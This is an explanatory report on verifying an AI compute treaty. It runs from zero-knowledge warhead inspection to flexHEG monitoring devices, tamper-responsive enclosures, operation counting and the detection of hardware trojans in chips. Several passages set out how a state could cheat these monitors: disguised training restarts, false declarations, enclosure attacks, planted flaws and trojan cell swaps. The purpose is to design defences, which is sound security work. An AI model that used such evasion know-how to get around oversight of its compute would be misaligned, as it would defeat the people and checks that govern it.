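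Suppose a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the beam, and the warhead blocks enough neutrons to reduce this to 600. The host preloads that detector with 400 bubbles. After the measurement it contains about 1,000, and so does every other detector in the array. If the host substitutes a decoy that lets through 700, the total is about 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so an excess of 100 would be suspicious even in a single detector.

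A genuine warhead therefore produces a flat picture. The random variation must also reveal nothing about the warhead. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the host has calibrated the preloads precisely, the result has the same statistics as an exposure with nothing in the beam. The inspector could have produced the same data without a warhead, and so learns nothing about its design.

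A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a decoy. To prevent this, the host must supply two preloaded arrays, and the inspector chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. A host with a decoy has an even chance of getting the wrong pairing. Glaser (2015), in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

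The 2014 results came from calculations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method with real neutrons, using a pattern of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They placed seven detectors behind the cubes and added up ten exposures for each arrangement. An object identical to the reference gave a flat result of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The test clearly exposed three of the four decoys: one with its cubes swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one missing a steel cube. The fourth, which had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one, deviated from the flat result by an amount that random variation would produce about 1.3 percent of the time. Philippe and colleagues therefore recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences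 this small.

They also worked out the odds for a more ambitious cheat. Suppose there are ten items, one of which is the genuine reference, and the host presents nine decoys along with nine preloads to match. The inspector assigns the preloads at random, so the only genuine preload goes to the genuine item one time in ten. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the host survives with probability β. The total chance of escape is at most

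1/10 + (9/10) × β

With β at 0.1, this comes to 19 percent, and a second independent round would reduce it to about 4 percent. The protocol also uses random selection for the equipment. The inspector picks some of the host's detectors for the inspection and can take others home to test.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories describe weaknesses in the original scheme in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The trusted reference warhead has to be present at every inspection, so the parties would have to keep it under watch between inspections. Mistakes can also reveal the secret. If the object is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges appear in the picture. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspector sees the host's preload, from which the radiograph is easy to work out, whereas an information barrier can fail without displaying anything.

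Fast-neutron measurements also can't reliably distinguish some materials, so a host could replace weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper material that blocks neutrons to a similar degree. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method that responds to individual isotopes. Each isotope absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at its own sharply defined energies. A gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead, whose isotopes absorb some of the rays at those energies. The remaining rays strike a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host, and shielded detectors record the foil's emissions. The less plutonium the warhead contains, the stronger the signal from the foil. An inspector can use the same foil to compare two warheads, but can't calculate how much plutonium either contains without knowing what is in the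 foil. Kemp's group tested the idea in simulations of a Soviet warhead, according to MIT News.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested the measurement on stand-ins for warheads in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). Their "genuine" object was a stack of depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic. In the main hoax, they replaced the uranium with lead, matching its mass per unit area to within 1 percent. The method distinguished the two with high confidence. Vavrek and colleagues concede that it is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the encrypted measurement and not just a yes or no, and it is somewhat uncertain what a clever analyst could extract from that measurement. Engel and Danagoulian later showed experimentally that a similar approach with neutrons is feasible,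 in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019).

Vavrek's team still used electronic detectors and digital analyzers, but this equipment doesn't have to protect secret information because the foil masks the signal before it arrives. The host therefore has much less to fear from letting the inspector examine the equipment afterwards, which eases the dispute over who handles it last.

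### Whether three decades of work failed

Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and have failed at anything more complex than "extremely minimal ASICs" (chips designed for a single task). In support, he quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method" for showing that electronics have no weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

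His link for the quotation leads to the 2016 paper by Kemp and colleagues. It is a research article that introduces a way to protect secrets without electronics, so they had a reason to dwell on what electronics can't do. Vavrek and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, similarly write that the absence of back doors in an electronic barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Kütt and Glaser, who do build electronic barriers, agree that nearly thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system, but they too were presenting a new device as the remedy. The pessimism comes mainly from inventors of alternatives, although no demonstration so far contradicts them.

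Kütt and Glaser also say that, to succeed, a device would have to be one the host accepts for measuring classified objects and whose results the inspector trusts with high confidence, which might mean examining the device afterwards. They find that nobody had met both conditions at once. The eight prototypes they compare, none of which had succeeded, include some with simple 8-bit processors, and their own Apple-based prototype had measured only laboratory sources. By this standard, Cankaya's exception for very minimal chips looks too generous.

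"Failed" is also too harsh because the host let an electronic system measure a real plutonium core at Los Alamos in 2000. The Russians never had the chance to authenticate that system fully, and no treaty required them to accept or reject it. Deterrence also does not require proof. An inspector who dismantles randomly chosen devices cannot prove that the rest are clean, but may still make cheating too risky to attempt. The history is a good reason for designers to avoid depending on a shared chip, as Cankaya advises, but it does not establish that rivals could never come to trust one.

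### From a warhead to a data center

Monitoring the traffic of AI chips takes far more processing than inspecting a warhead, and vintage processors are too slow for it. Kütt and Glaser note that the 6502 has a few thousand transistors, while today's processors have billions. Their Apple needs about 50 microseconds to record a single gamma ray. Even if a 6502 running at 1 MHz could take in a byte on every clock tick, it would handle only 8 million bits a second, while a single fast network link in an AI data center carries many billions.

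The warhead inspectors' principle of keeping electronics simple is still useful. Cankaya wants the network taps, which hash a data center's traffic, to have minimal logic that nobody can reprogram. But even a tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya estimates that it takes years to secure such processors well enough to satisfy just one government's security agencies. Designers can keep the shared parts, such as fiber splitters, simple only by giving the complex work to processors that only one side trusts.

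Data centers would also need many more devices than a team of warhead inspectors, which makes it easier for a few altered ones to escape random selection. If a prover supplies 10,000 monitoring devices and has altered 5 percent of them, a verifier who dismantles just 59 at random has a better than 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. But if 5 altered devices are enough to conceal a forbidden project, dismantling 20 will miss all of them 99 percent of the time. A warhead inspection may use a single device, but a data center uses every device that the verifier does not dismantle, including any altered ones. The verifier could reduce the danger by placing the devices at random, so that the prover can't put the altered ones beside the chips it wants to hide.

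A warhead detector works for minutes or hours and can then be switched off, while a device in a data center runs for months on a live cable. This makes it easier for the prover to operate a hidden switch, because it can conceal the trigger in the traffic the device reads. Continuous operation also gives the verifier far more opportunities to check. Marleau and colleagues estimate that a single neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and doubt that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. Cankaya expects a system for AI chips to screen millions of workloads a day.

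Random selection therefore carries over best when the verifier applies it to records as well as devices. In the neutron experiment, the host had to prepare its detectors before learning which object each would face. In Cankaya's system, the prover must hand over hashes of its traffic before learning which records the verifier will ask to examine. Marleau's panel had doubts about the neutron scheme but thought letting the inspector choose at the last minute was valuable with any type of detector.

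Warheads of a given type stay much the same for years, so the two sides can agree on one test and keep using it. AI developers change their models and software constantly, and the treaty's rules would probably change too. Cankaya's replaceable screening software could be updated to match these changes, but the parties would have to review new code for as long as the treaty lasts, which makes joint design harder. An inspector could not read this code in an afternoon, as they could the Apple's 4,000-byte program.

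Physical zero-knowledge measurement does not carry over directly, since no radiation signature reveals whether an AI model is on an approved list. A hash can handle the simpler task of showing that two things are identical, without the problems of random noise or misaligned objects. But a matching hash does not show whether the computation behind it broke a rule. Cankaya would check that by having computers examine the records in a sealed environment, or by using mathematical zero-knowledge proofs about the computation if these become practical.

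A leak would also have different consequences. The dimensions of a warhead's plutonium core amount to a few numbers, which could help another state build a weapon and would remain sensitive for decades. An AI model is an enormous file that a newer model may soon make obsolete. Cankaya can therefore tolerate a small leak that a warhead designer might not. A malicious device could reveal one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, so he proposes that the parties agree on a limit on faults and investigate if the device exceeds it. At a limit of 1,000 faults a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 22 million years. Stealing a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about six hours, so the prover would have to keep its keys where the device can't read them.

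## Open hardware and firmware designs

Devices that monitor AI chips will be much harder to inspect than Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe. A maker can still share a device's design with its rival, but what the rival can check depends on how much the maker discloses.

### Four degrees of openness

At a minimum, the maker can publish a specification, which describes what the device should do. Beijing could then check that an American device is supposed to send one hash an hour and accept no command to stop the chips. It could also build a compatible device. But it would have no evidence that the American maker had followed the specification.

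The maker can go further and let inspectors chosen by the rival read its source code, the human-readable form of a program, and the similar code that describes the chip's logic. The inspectors can look for hidden switches and ask the designers to justify their choices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes such reviews for the early stage of an agreement, when states would have to rely on chips made without a rival's oversight. Private review protects trade secrets, but the maker can limit the inspectors' time and tools, and it can learn from their questions what worries them.

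Public source code lifts these restrictions. A government can search the code at home for years without revealing which parts it is studying, and researchers in other countries can search it too. But the device runs firmware, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code. A dishonest maker could publish clean source code and install firmware that contains a few extra instructions.

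A reproducible build closes this gap. The maker publishes the source code, the exact compiler version and every build setting, and removes anything that would vary between builds, such as the date. Anyone who then builds the firmware the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical copy, and therefore the same hash. Beijing can build the firmware itself and compare its hash with the one the device reports through attestation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest something similar in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*: chip owners could compile firmware updates from open source code.

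Matching hashes don't rule out tampering. If both governments use the same tampered compiler, they will produce the same tampered firmware and their hashes will match, so they also need to examine the compiler. A chip could also run the right firmware and still contain a circuit that isn't in the published design.

### The flexHEG proposal

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed open device that would sit beside an AI chip and check how the chip's owner uses it. Its two main parts would be a guarantee processor, which does the checking, and a secure enclosure around both the processor and the AI chip. David Dalrymple, of the British research funding agency ARIA, devised the original concept, and ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it that appeared in 2025.

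In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) call for the whole design to be open source so that all parties can independently verify that the devices function as claimed. This is slightly too optimistic, because the source code lets them verify the design but not each finished device. Cryptographic proofs could in theory verify some of the same claims without new hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says they remain "egregiously expensive" for AI.

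Petrie, Aarne and colleagues prefer to put the guarantee processor on its own chip. Outsiders can audit a small open chip more easily than a block inside a closed one, and chipmakers can reuse it with different AI chips. The main drawback is that a smuggler who intercepts AI chips before assembly gets them without the guarantee processor. The maker could prevent this by pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the AI chip won't run without the guarantee processor.

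The guarantee processor needs reliable information about the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would place a component called an interlock on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had outlined this idea, with instructions passing through the added processor before the AI chip could load them. The interlock can work without details of the AI chip's internal design, which helps when the chip's maker won't disclose them. It also encrypts outgoing data, and because the guarantee processors control the keys, they can identify which chips are working together.

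The closer the interlock is to the AI chip, the faster it has to work. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighboring chips and 128 over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 percent for traffic between neighboring chips and 0.5 percent for network traffic.

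They consider the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data center, the most promising place for outside developers to start. Operators can already replace it with another company's version. But in the Nvidia racks that Petrie and Aarne describe, 72 AI chips exchange data over separate links that bypass this controller. An interlock in the controller would detect work that spreads across racks, but to check work within a single rack it would have to read the chips' memory, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

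The parties decide which rules to load and whether the guarantee processor should enforce them. The rules might cap the size of training runs, require safety tests at set intervals or allow a model to run only on approved chips. Dalrymple originally envisioned fully automatic enforcement that wouldn't require the chip to report to anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, partly because a chip can't observe its user's intentions. For example, a search for software flaws may involve the same computation whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

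To check more technical rules, Petrie and Aarne would have developers declare each operation as the AI chip performs it. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random sample. They would like it to have about 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to keep up with one of that chip's 192 processing units. Suppose it rechecks one operation in 192, and the declarations include 600 false ones. The chance of catching at least one is

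1 − (191/192)^600 ≈ 0.96

A forbidden training run would probably need far more than 600 false declarations, so a small processor could expose it, as long as the processor receives the true inputs and results.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures

The prover physically holds the device, so the verifier needs some assurance that nobody has opened and rewired it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has broken in. Seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use could provide a basic version. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a break-in as it happens and reacts. Its walls might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, and a battery could keep the sensors running if the power fails.

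When the sensors detect a break-in, the device can erase its keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it, or by permanently closing thousands of tiny switches called antifuses. Alternatively, the device can derive its secret key from the electrical properties of its enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

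Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification, where the opponent is cheating in secret. Enforcement is harder, because a state that openly abandons the treaty won't care about broken seals. For enforcement, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. But a prover will fear a self-destruct mechanism that its rival might learn to trigger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A tamper-evident enclosure avoids this danger, which seems a strong reason for rivals to begin with verification alone.

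In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought such attackers likely could, though they found the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters because an attacker might need to open only one device to steal a model, but thousands or more to evade a limit on training.

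AI chips are also hard to enclose. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tampering tools. The chips also fail often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 chips and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. If each enclosure holds one chip, staff can replace the whole unit when the chip fails. An enclosure around a rack would be quicker to develop, but it would need spare chips inside or a repair procedure that a prover could not use to disguise tampering.

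### Counting operations across many chips

A treaty might limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of AI training, used to train a model. Petrie and Aarne describe how flexHEGs could count them when many chips train a model together.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result and that count to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends back its result with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

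Each interlock therefore keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data:

1. The operator turns every chip off and on again to erase stored data. Each interlock then gives itself a new session number and a count of zero.
2. The interlock raises its own count as its chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log.
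4. The receiving interlock copies any entries that it lacks. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

If cᵢ is the count for chip i in the receiver's log, and cᵢ′ is the count in the log that arrives, the receiver sets

cᵢ = max(cᵢ, cᵢ′)

and the total for its data is the sum of all the cᵢ. In the example, B's log reaches A with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, and A gets the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes.

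A developer could still try to hide work by training a model up to the limit, saving the result and feeding it into a "new" training run disguised as ordinary data. The interlock therefore hashes incoming data and records its volume. An auditor can later confirm that the data are genuine, or that the same hash already existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, at least 30 months.

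This method assumes that each interlock can measure how many operations its chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's performance counters, analyzing its instructions or estimating the number from its power use. The counters are part of the closed AI chip, so a verifier may not trust them. Power use is harder to falsify but gives only an approximate count. The final total can be no more accurate than these local figures, and a verifier would be wise to compare several of them.

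### Time, cost and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. They outline a program costing $10 million to $100 million for developers who don't make AI chips. Their estimates for its projects add up to about 40 person-years at the low end and more than 90 at the high end. The guarantee processor could account for almost half of the higher figure.

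Deployment could take two to four years if the devices proved easy to add to existing hardware. Otherwise, chipmakers would have to build them into new products. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. On those figures, a manufacturer that started in October 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and the autumn of 2034.

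The prototypes that the flexHEG reports mention are modest. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software, for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The 2025 study mentions a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which are useful but don't test the interlock or the enclosure, where the hardest engineering problems lie. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still calls flexHEGs "conceptual".

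### Proving that code is correct

A rival that searches open source code and finds no flaws can't be sure there are none. Formal verification can provide stronger evidence. Engineers state mathematically what a program must do, then prove that the code meets this specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. If the code, specification and proof are all public, a rival can use its own software to check the proof and doesn't have to trust the people who wrote it.

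In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, Dalrymple (2025) argues that this approach can make software unhackable. He says HACMS, a project the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs". In his view, if attackers and defenders of software are both as capable as possible, "the defender just wins". Much work remains, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, a small operating-system core, and formally verifying them. He expects AI to make such work much cheaper, but is less certain that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack.

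His claim about software is plausible only if the specification captures everything that matters and the chip executes the code faithfully. Attackers can undermine faithful execution by replacing a device's firmware and disturbing its power supply at the moment it checks the new firmware's signature. On an unprotected device, the check may pass even though the checking code is correct. Designers can make this attack harder by repeating the check several times.

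Specifications can also be difficult to write. The rule "accept new firmware only if it carries the required signatures" is short and precise, but a guarantee that no future update will ever add a back door requires a formal definition of a back door, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers quite difficult to provide. In their companion report on international uses, Aarne and Petrie find physical defenses much less suited to formal verification than firmware, software and the logic of the guarantee processor. They suggest that states may need to collaborate closely on new tamper protections instead.

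### Open security chips and closed AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* names two existing open designs that developers of a guarantee processor could extend: OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, and Caliptra, the industry group CHIPS Alliance's root of trust for data-center chips. The company zeroRISC has worked on secure boot for OpenTitan that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

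Besides doing the usual work of a root of trust, a guarantee processor has to read an AI chip's memory and recheck some of its calculations. One in a network controller also has to handle traffic of 800 gigabits a second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would still take 10 to 40 person-years, even though they expect developers to build on OpenTitan or something similar.

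AI chips are mostly closed. Each Nvidia chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute, but Nvidia's own designs are generally proprietary. Some of these processors make up the GPU System Processor, which can access everything on the chip. Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of the security code, but a rival state can't check the proof without seeing the code. Nvidia's drivers, which turn AI programs into machine instructions, are also proprietary.

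*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* urges companies to open modules such as the GPU System Processor. Until they do, a Chinese buyer will still have much of the same worry about American chips, even if the guarantee processor is open. If the maker had hidden a kill switch in the closed firmware, an interlock might block a signal sent to trigger it, but couldn't stop a timer inside the chip from triggering it.

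### A flaw that only one side finds

Even if the United States and China published the full design of a flexHEG, reproduced its firmware and installed the device in both countries, an American team could discover a serious flaw that Chinese experts had missed. The United States could then use the flaw to falsify reports from its own data centers or to attack the devices in China.

Both sides have the same access to the design, but the side with more experts is likelier to find such flaws. Imagine that the design contains ten flaws. The stronger side has a 50 percent chance of finding each one and the weaker side a 20 percent chance, and the searches are independent. The chance that the stronger side finds a particular flaw and the weaker side misses it is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The stronger side's chance of holding at least one such secret is

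1 − (1 − 0.4)^10 ≈ 0.99

The same calculation gives the weaker side a 65 percent chance. If formal verification had eliminated nine of the ten flaws, the chances would fall to 40 percent for the stronger side and 10 percent for the weaker. The stronger side would keep its advantage, but it would usually have nothing to exploit.

Openness also makes it harder for a state to exploit a flaw it discovers. Because attestation reveals which firmware a device is running, Washington could not secretly repair its own devices. It would have to disclose the flaw or leave American chips vulnerable if Beijing found it too. This might not trouble Washington if it could protect its data centers in some other way, or if it felt sure that Beijing would never find the flaw.

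Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two of them produce. This would protect against a flaw introduced by one manufacturer, but not against a flaw in a design that all three used. To protect against that too, the states would need three independently written designs, which would cost much more.

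A state that helps design the device might plant a flaw in it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure vulnerable to one specific type of laser attack, and concede that such weaknesses may be very difficult to guard against with confidence. Publishing the enclosure's design would let the other side's experts look for the weakness, but they would need to know enough about lasers to recognize it.

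### Whether openness helps attackers

Publishing a design saves attackers the trouble of reverse-engineering it. Makers of security hardware commonly keep their defenses secret, and Petrie and Aarne note that attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. They found four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. The sellers, IBM and Private Machines, have released little information about how the devices resist tampering. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though someone broke an older IBM model.

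The flexHEG researchers see some value in secrecy themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might help to obscure the system that collects information from the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne also discuss software for guessing what a chip is doing from patterns such as its power use. A prover that didn't know how this software worked would find it much harder to fool.

But secrets of this kind are hard to keep from a rival state, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. If one of the two states made the device, it already knows how the defenses work, and a closed design hides them only from the other state. Cryptographers generally publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, because they can replace a stolen key far more easily than a compromised algorithm. The same reasoning supports publishing a guarantee processor's firmware, since the parties can correct a flaw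 with an update.

There is less reason to publish enclosure designs, because a physical weakness stays in every device already installed. A prover that could confirm a seal contained no electronics might let the verifier keep some of the seal's details secret. It would have much more reason to demand the full design of an enclosure that could destroy the chips inside.

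## Checking that a finished chip matches its published design

Even if the United States publishes every design file for its monitoring device, Chinese engineers can't tell from the files whether the particular chip they receive matches the design. Firmware is easier to check, because a hash shows whether the installed program is the published version. A chip's physical circuitry can't be hashed, so inspectors have to measure it or look at it, and its smallest features are thousands of times narrower than a hair.

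A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It might leak data, switch off a protection or stop the chip, and the chip's owner can't remove it with an update. There is little public evidence that anyone has used one. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, knew of no reported trojan outside research, though they add that basic tools are enough to make one. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* also finds a striking lack of publicly confirmed cases. Perhaps attackers rarely bother because software is easier to attack, or perhaps nobody has caught them.

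### From design files to an installed chip

Engineers first describe the chip's logic in text files, often buying some blocks of it from other companies. Design software turns this description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, which gives the position of every transistor and wire. Some owners hire an outside design house to do these conversions. An engineer, a supplier of blocks or a maker of design software could therefore alter the chip before anyone manufactures it. All of this work begins and ends with files, so publishing them helps both states check it. They can read the description, repeat the conversions and use equivalence checking, a mathematical comparison, to confirm that the gates carry out the described logic.

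Reviewers can also find honest mistakes in a published design. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine one module of an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. In simulation, the module passed 30 of 31 test requests on to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The researchers stress that this is a vulnerability only if the surrounding chip lets untrusted requests reach the module.

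Much of the research on trojans leaves out the design stage. Sisejkovic and colleagues treat the owner of the design as trustworthy, and Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house. Neither assumption suits a treaty in which the rival may have designed the chip. The two governments would need open designs to guard against a dishonest designer, and inspections of finished chips to guard against tampering by anyone who handles the chip afterwards.

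The layout file goes next to a mask shop, which makes the photomasks, the stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon. Someone who intercepted the file, or an employee with access, could change it on the way. Dorschel and colleagues recommend submitting the file with authentication and integrity protection, strictly controlling access, and keeping a traceable log of changes. These measures protect the file only until production starts.

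The foundry then prints the circuit onto silicon wafers, and its machine operators could depart from the layout. Designers can arrange a layout so that additions are harder to fit in. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totaling 23 chip designers, repaired weak layouts while three experts played the attackers. Once the chips are made, the owner has to rely on examining them.

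Packaging firms cut up the wafers, mount the chips and add their external electrical connections. They could substitute a different chip or add a component. According to *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023), most packaging contractors are outside the United States, so an American device could well pass through a third country. An X-ray of the package can reveal an extra component. If the chip received its own signing key before packaging, attestation can expose a substitute that lacks the key. Seals and guards have to protect the device from then until it is installed, as they would a warhead detector.

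SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, warns that no single company can see the whole supply chain. Checks on the chain also provide little assurance if the checker is colluding with the party it checks. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) considers adversaries who cooperate in this way. Two rival governments have to assume such collusion by default.

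### Tests that leave the chip working

Manufacturers already test chips by feeding in electrical signals and checking the output. These tests are meant to catch accidental defects, but they miss some. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) puts the number of defective data-center chips that escape manufacturing tests at ten or more times the industry's targets. A trojan is harder to find than a defect because its maker can design it to stay inactive during tests. If it responds only to one particular 64-bit number, an examiner who tried a billion different numbers a second for a year would cover about 0.2 percent of the possibilities.

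An examiner can also measure a chip's power use and the electromagnetic signals it emits, since extra circuits may change both. These measurements must be compared with those of a clean chip. The verifier could get this reference by measuring a few chips, then taking them apart to confirm that they match the design. But a trojan of a few gates may change the readings by less than the ordinary variation between chips. Dorschel and colleagues consider these tests cheap enough to use routinely but expect them to provide only limited assurance against a well-hidden trojan.

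Some imaging methods also leave the chip intact. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can image the circuits through the back of the chip, but the light's wavelength, roughly a thousand nanometers, is far too long to show individual transistors in a modern chip. X-rays can reveal much finer detail in three dimensions, but the sharpest images so far have required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that can fill a large building. A treaty inspectorate could perhaps send selected chips to a synchrotron, but it could hardly send every chip in a data center.

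### Microscopes that destroy the chip

A scanning electron microscope can show features a few nanometers across, but the examiner first has to expose them. A chip's transistors lie beneath many layers of metal wiring. The examiner can reach them from the back by grinding and etching away the silicon, but this leaves most of the wiring hidden. The examiner can also strip the chip from the front one layer at a time, photograph each layer, and compare the whole stack with the layout. This reveals changes to the wiring that an image from the back would miss, but it takes longer and costs more. It also requires software that researchers are still developing to trace the wires' complicated shapes.

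Both methods destroy the chip, so no chip that goes into service has been examined this way. The verifier has to choose samples at random, as warhead inspectors proposed to do with detectors. How well this works depends on where the tampering took place. A change to a photomask appears in every chip printed with that mask, so one sample is enough if the examiner can recognize the change. If a packaging firm swaps ten chips out of ten thousand, the examiner will probably never see one of them. A foundry could also switch between two sets of masks, in which case the verifier would need samples from every batch.

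### Forty changes on four chips

In a 2023 experiment, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well examiners can recognize changes in real chips. Their opponent was Thorben Moos, a researcher who had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. Smaller numbers denote newer, denser processes.

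Moos could not add trojans to finished chips, so he altered the design files instead. The files and the chips then differed in 40 places, and the examiners did not know where or how. They prepared the chips, took several thousand microscope images from the back, and used software to compare the images with the files. The hardest part, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, was lining the images up precisely with the layout. On the 28-nanometer chip, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of circuits.

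The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes. Their software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of logic from which designers assemble a chip. People could check that many false alarms by hand.

All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. Dorschel and colleagues report that in 24 of the 40 changes, Moos had exchanged one standard cell for another. Six of these exchanges were on the 28-nanometer chip, and the examiners missed half of them. Puschner's team hoped that cleaner samples and better microscopes would solve the problem.

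### Cells that look alike

Dorschel, Moos and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out whether better microscopes would be enough. They suspected that some cells with different functions might look the same.

They compared cells by their vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, they took 50 examples, lined them up and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then laid the resulting patterns over each other in pairs and calculated

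similarity = matching vias / all vias in both cells

If two cells have eight vias each and six of them coincide, 12 of the 16 vias match, so the similarity is 0.75. A score of 1 means the method cannot distinguish the cells, no matter how clean the image is.

At 40, 65 and 90 nanometers, the average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37. At 28 nanometers it was 0.5, and five pairs of cells with different functions had a similarity of 1. In most of the closest lookalike pairs, one cell outputs a 1 wherever the other outputs a 0.

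The method also did better than Puschner's at finding the original exchanges:

| Process | Exchanges found by Puschner's team | False alarms | Exchanges found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms | Pairs that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

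The perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because Moos had not deliberately picked cells that resembled each other. When Dorschel and colleagues considered an attacker who used only the closest lookalikes, their method missed most swaps within the five identical pairs at 28 nanometers. At 65 nanometers, where no pair is identical, it still missed about half the swaps for two of the ten closest pairs because of poor images.

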